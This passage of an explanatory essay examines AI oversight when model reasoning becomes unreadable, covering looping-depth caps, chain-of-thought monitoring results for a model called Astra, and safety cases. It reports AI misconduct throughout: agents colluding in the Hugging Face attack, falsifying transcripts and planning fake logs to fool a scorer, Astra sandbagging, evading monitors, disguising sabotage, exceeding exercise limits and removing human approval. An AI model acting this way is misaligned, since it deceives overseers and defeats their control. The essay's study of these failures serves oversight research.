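A cap therefore needs a number, and researchers disagree about what it should be. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth would allow Astra, if Pachocki's figure is right. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind isn't very worried about that much depth, but he worries about a slippery slope towards many more loops. Some researchers would allow no deliberate step in this direction, and Hashim reports that they see even a small one as "crossing the Rubicon". A total ban on looping is easier to defend against gradual exceptions, but it would also forbid a small looped model with less silent depth than an ordinary large one, which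 makes little sense if depth is the concern.

Rivals who don't comply are a harder problem. Researchers have published the methods for latent feedback and looping, so any well-funded developer can try them, and the White House accord covers only American companies. Each company has reason to want a common limit but also to exceed it in secret. Carroll's argument offers some hope, since a company that can't monitor its own agents may not dare to use them for valuable work, though a company under pressure could easily discover this too late.

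Anyone can work out the depth of an open-weight model, so a Chinese company that releases its weights is easier to check than an American company that keeps its designs secret. Outsiders would still know nothing about models the company hadn't released.

Inspecting a closed model could expose trade secrets, but a depth figure alone gives away very little. Under Redwood's formula, the 60-layer model described earlier has a depth of 5,160. A 30-layer model with the same vector length and context that runs its layers twice before each token also has a depth of 30 × 86 × 2 = 5,160, so outsiders can't tell from the number whether the model loops. They do need a reason to believe the number. Redwood Research thinks auditors could get one without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report a false figure. Interviews are weaker evidence than an inspection, but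 a false figure would require many engineers to stay silent.

A broad ban could forbid harmless shorthand, such as symbolic notes on a game or a trace without filler words. A general-purpose grader that scores legibility could penalise both. A narrower rule would require only that a trusted reader can recover a trace's meaning with a published glossary and reasonable effort. Under that rule, a developer could use a compact notation if the developer wrote the glossary and checked that the model kept to it.

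An architecture rule that strictly capped unreadable encodings would have forbidden DiffusionGemma if it counted the model's vectors as unreadable, even though the model worked just as well without most of the information in them. Regulators could let developers exceed the cap if their model passed a test of how well it works with that information removed. But they would then have to decide how rigorous the test must be, and an architecture rule was supposed to avoid that argument.

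## What oversight remains if the encoding is accepted?

If a developer uses a model whose reasoning nobody else can read, overseers can still see the model's inputs, such as the user's request and any web pages it opened. They can also see its tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other programs, the replies it gets back, and its final output. They can check its effects too, such as which files changed and where data went.

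Monitoring a model's actions is often enough to catch serious harm, because a model can't wipe a database without sending a command to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, concludes that a monitor could flag many kinds of highly destructive action without seeing any reasoning. It's much harder to tell from actions alone why a model acted, what it plans to do next, whether it did its best and whether it suspected it was being tested.

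The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises, and in some runs it attacked software projects outside the exercise. Astra often considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning before it went past them. An overseer who saw only the attack couldn't tell whether Astra had misunderstood those limits or ignored them.

An overseer who can read a model's reasoning can see its plans before it acts on them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) quotes one of the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as it considered whether to write a fake, cleaned-up log of its own work for the scoring program to find. Someone reading that thought could have stopped the agent before it wrote the log. Without access to the reasoning, an overseer would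 have had to recognise the finished log as a fake.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, may leave no suspicious action to detect. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake, so someone who saw only the answers would underestimate the model's knowledge.

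Good behaviour is also harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. In 9.6 percent of them, Astra's reasoning showed signs that the model suspected it was being evaluated, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the reasoning had been unreadable, those runs would have looked like any others.

### Three monitors and one model

Astra still writes reasoning that people can mostly read, so it is a case of partial loss. OpenAI measured the loss by having Astra do a task and asking a second model a question about what it had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. The score depends on two rates:

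$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{share of true cases caught} \times \text{share of other cases cleared}$$

A monitor that catches 80 percent of the influenced answers and clears 90 percent of the rest scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none of the uninfluenced ones.

OpenAI repeated the tests with three monitors that saw different parts of the record:

| What the monitor sees, besides the inputs | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
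|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for longer traces |
| Actions only (tool calls, their results and final outputs) | Higher |
| Reasoning and actions | Lower at most lengths |

Of the three monitors, the two that could read the reasoning did substantially better than the one that saw only actions. Astra's improvement was with this weakest monitor, and part of it is hardly reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. In two other tests, the improvement was more meaningful because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the hint that had influenced them.

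Most of the decline in the reasoning-only scores came from short traces. Astra often wrote little or nothing, and what it wrote tended to leave out the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. But a longer trace didn't help in a test on health questions, where a planted change in the prompt shifted Astra's answers and Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that seemed independent of the change.

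A monitor can do better with relevant excerpts from the record than with all of it. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* compared several ways of giving monitors information across eight pairings of monitor and test. The best method in seven of them used one model to pick out relevant excerpts and another to judge them, while full access to reasoning and actions worked best in only one. Filtered reasoning was still much more useful than no reasoning, so the finding doesn't support discarding the trace.

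### When the model tries not to get caught

Those scores come from a model that had no instruction to hide anything. OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave in controlled tests and varied what it knew about the monitor. When the instructions didn't mention a monitor, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When Astra learned that such a monitor was present, it wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks, although nobody had told Astra to evade it. Some successful attacks came with no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught all of them.

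Sabotage tests gave a similar result. A specialised monitor with access to everything missed almost no sabotage, but OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give it the highest priority, the level that alerts the security team. In one of the rare runs that got past the specialised monitor, Astra presented the harmful change as a permitted test while continuing legitimate work, and the monitor accepted that explanation even though it had seen the change.

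Access to the actions helped much less with sandbagging. When OpenAI told the models to covertly underperform on the dangerous-knowledge test, the reasoning-only monitor caught less than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of the production system, which reads the full record, caught close to none from either model. On a programming test, it caught fewer than half of Astra's cases when the model wasn't told to hide them, and 2.1 percent when it was. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly.

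That first layer looks for misconduct in general, and a monitor built to detect sandbagging might do better with the same record. But actions provide less evidence of sandbagging than of any other misbehaviour. A developer who accepts an unreadable encoding should expect tests of what the model can do to become less trustworthy, even if the monitors still catch every attack on a server.

### Why did Astra become harder to monitor?

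OpenAI's explanation begins with Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning. UK AISI estimated that, without it, Astra solves half of competition maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. In OpenAI's own tests with written reasoning switched off, Astra could also do many more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer, so it could not write its working in the answer instead.

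Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI gave the models ordinary test questions with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning ran 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The question only required it to recall a name, so the example doesn't show that Astra could hide a long calculation behind such a description.

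OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. It is also quite confident that changes to the architecture, which now includes some looping, don't explain the extra control. It found that this control rose along with the ability to work without writing, but also during Astra's reinforcement learning. That hadn't happened with earlier models, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

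Critics doubt that greater capability explains the whole decline, because the decline is larger than the trend in earlier models would suggest. Some suspect the looping, and others suspect the training data, which may now contain many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning. Critics also note that scores fell most on tests where candid reasoning would count against the model.

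A short trace could mean that a model had no need to write more or that it had learned not to. Astra wrote less in the experiment where it learned about the monitor, which is evidence that the second can happen. That doesn't explain the lower scores in tests that never mentioned a monitor. OpenAI's account fits those reasonably well, since most of the gap disappeared in longer traces. The cause affects the remedy, because developers might be able to reverse a bad habit from training but can't easily make a model need more written steps for a problem it can already solve silently.

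OpenAI has promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit, without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization". Past that limit, it would need new evidence that a model's good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations. The promise doesn't specify the limit, how OpenAI would measure it or who would decide whether the new evidence was good enough. The evidence also needn't involve readable reasoning. OpenAI says monitoring could instead use activations, or "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise even if a future model reasoned entirely in vectors.

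OpenAI said in September that it would share more about its approach in the coming months. The system card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no revision that adds a limit. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's Tomek Korbak as writing that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". Activation decoders aren't yet reliable enough to replace it.

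### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

When something goes wrong, overseers also need to find out what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the July attack. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

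The agents were working on a hacking benchmark and should have been isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators could reconstruct much of this from messages and actions. Using the more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, they could chart when agents arrived, what they were working on and how one agent assigned tasks to others. Some messages were in a dense shorthand of capital letters and underscores, but people could still work out what they meant.

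The agents' reasoning provided much of the evidence about motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the benchmark's answers. Many of them had an impossible task and were already confident that it had no legitimate solution. Agents also recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. Better protection of the answers might not have been enough to prevent the attack, because these agents had a reason to attack anything that could reveal how the scorer worked.

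The record of actions was not fully reliable. Agents found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run, and roughly 7 percent of the transcripts investigators evaluated contained such false entries, all on a small scale. The agents showed no similar interest in altering their written reasoning, even though anyone with the full transcript could read it. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all. An overseer who had given up on the reasoning and trusted the list of commands would have relied on the part of the record that the agents were trying to falsify. Logs kept by other systems, such as the servers that received the commands, would be a safer source.

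Written reasoning may be less helpful in other inquiries. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that planned to alter a transcript wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. An agent trying to hide its motive from human investigators might have written much less of it down. Outside investigators may also have less to read than Wijk and colleagues did. UK AISI tested Astra through OpenAI's user access, which provides summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

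The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since listed the questions it thinks such an investigation should answer, including how an agent's reasoning evolved, whether it tried to deceive people and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Without readable traces, investigators could still approach the last question by rerunning the agents under altered conditions, but they would have no direct way to answer the first.

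### The two-part safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The simplest kind argues that the model isn't capable of it. For models too capable for that, Schulz proposed an argument in two parts in October 2025:

1. The model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought.
2. If the model uses its chain of thought to work towards a catastrophe, a monitor will notice.

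The argument requires only that the model be unable to do the dangerous work without writing something that reveals it. The written reasoning need not be a complete account of how the model thinks, and the model may write irrelevant remarks or solve harmless problems silently.

Suppose overseers list 100 dangerous tasks. The model can do 2 of them without written reasoning and another 38 only with it, and the monitor catches 95 percent of attempts at those 38. If the model tried every task it could do, about 2 + 0.05 × 38 = 3.9 attempts would get past the monitor. If the reasoning became unreadable and the monitor caught none, all 40 would. If the reasoning stayed readable but the model learned to do 20 of the 40 tasks without writing it out, 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 21 would get past, so much of the safety case can fail even when the written reasoning is in plain English.

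To test the first part, developers stop the model from writing its reasoning and see which dangerous tasks it can still do. They also have to stop it from reasoning in its answer, or the test will overestimate what it can do without written reasoning. The test can also underestimate this if it doesn't bring out the model's full ability. Schulz points out that some models do better when they produce meaningless filler tokens, which give them extra computation, and that a model might deliberately underperform.

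For the second part, developers try to make the model hide dangerous reasoning from the monitor. They can explain how the monitor works, suggest ways around it, give the model private space to plan, or train it directly against the monitor. Schulz argues that a test for a widely deployed model must include every kind of help that a prompt could provide, because the model may come across the same advice in ordinary use. If developers train the model against the monitor, they must decide how much training makes a fair test, as in Hubinger's sabotage tests.

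The second part fails if the written notation is unreadable. The first part can still hold, because the test removes the trace whatever notation it uses. With a rare language, the second part fails only for a monitor that can't read it, and a good separate translator could fix that. Schulz would also accept a system that extracts a readable version from an encoded or latent trace, provided that dangerous reasoning couldn't go undetected.

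Latent reasoning weakens the two-part case more. Stopping the model from writing words doesn't stop its latent steps, so the first test has to allow them. If the model does all its reasoning in latent steps, the developers must show that it isn't dangerous with its full reasoning ability. That is the simple argument from inability, which the two-part case was meant to replace.

Astra gives reason to doubt the first part. It can now do more without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's tests suggest that when it evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning, it mostly did so on tasks it could complete that way. To test the second part, OpenAI gave Astra programming work and secret maths problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to hide the answers in its code. Astra solved some of the problems, but a monitor that saw everything always noticed the maths.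 OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* considers OpenAI's claims about steganography unjustified. The monitor knew to look for irrelevant maths, and maths is hard to disguise. A harmful plan could use the written trace less obviously. For example, a model that intends to steal data might note file sizes and the times when a server is quiet, which would look like ordinary administration, and leave only the decision to steal unwritten. The second part of the safety case depends on the monitor recognising such notes as dangerous, and the maths test provides little evidence that it would.

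### When might less oversight be acceptable?

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It concludes that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. Taylor describes monitoring actions as a minimum that isn't sufficient by itself.

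UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether action monitoring and control will be enough to prevent harm. Control means safeguards that limit what a model can do even if it is working against its developers. For example, software can block a suspicious action, undo it or make the model try again. People who are willing to accept an unreadable encoding usually rely on some combination of four conditions.

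The first is low stakes. If a model sorts public documents, it may not matter much why it put one in the wrong folder. But the harm a model can do depends on what it can reach, which may have little to do with its task. The Hugging Face agents, for example, were taking a test. Small failures can also add up. A model that does slightly poor work on thousands of safety experiments could mislead a company without producing any single result that anyone would think to investigate.

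Narrow permissions address some of this by limiting what the model can reach. Clear instructions also help. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A network with no internet connection is better still, but the Hugging Face agents were supposed to be isolated, and they communicated through a shared store of software packages that nobody had intended for messages. A model may also widen permissions itself. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper for checking code. Astra gave the helper permission to take every action available in the connected services and turned off the requirement for a person to approve each one. Narrow permissions also rule out many of the jobs that make such a model valuable.

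A third defence is to allow only actions that people can reverse, such as deleting a file that has a backup or making a payment that is held for a day. Leaking a password or showing someone a private document can't be reversed. Even when an action is reversible, somebody has to notice the problem while there is still time to undo it, and false log entries make that less likely. This defence is especially weak against sandbagging, where a model hides a dangerous ability during a test, because there is no harmful action to reverse. If the company releases the model because of the test result, it can withdraw the model later but can't undo the harm the model has already done.

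OpenAI relies most on the fourth condition, strong evidence that the model is aligned, meaning it has no inclination to misbehave. It calls alignment the main way to avoid harm and treats monitoring as an additional safeguard. In the replayed coding tasks, its monitor raised 73 serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra, 53 percent fewer. The difference remained when OpenAI excluded runs in which either model's reasoning showed signs that the model suspected it was being evaluated.

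This evidence depends partly on being able to read Astra's reasoning, which is becoming harder. The monitor that counted the flags and the check for suspicion of a test both used that reasoning. A model that writes less may suspect a test without showing it, so excluding the visible cases may leave others in. Apollo Research ran its own tests for deception and found that Astra mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Because of this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way. If the trace had been fully unreadable, Apollo couldn't have measured how often the model suspected a test, and the same low rates would have seemed too reassuring.

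All four conditions can also stop holding after a developer has accepted the encoding. Taylor recommends that companies state which properties their safety claims rely on and forecast how long those properties will last, so that people don't keep relying on claims that no longer hold. Outsiders currently can't check much of this. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many reach a human reviewer after later filters. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees flagged independently, which is a weak test if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor and the share of staged attacks that their monitors send to a person.
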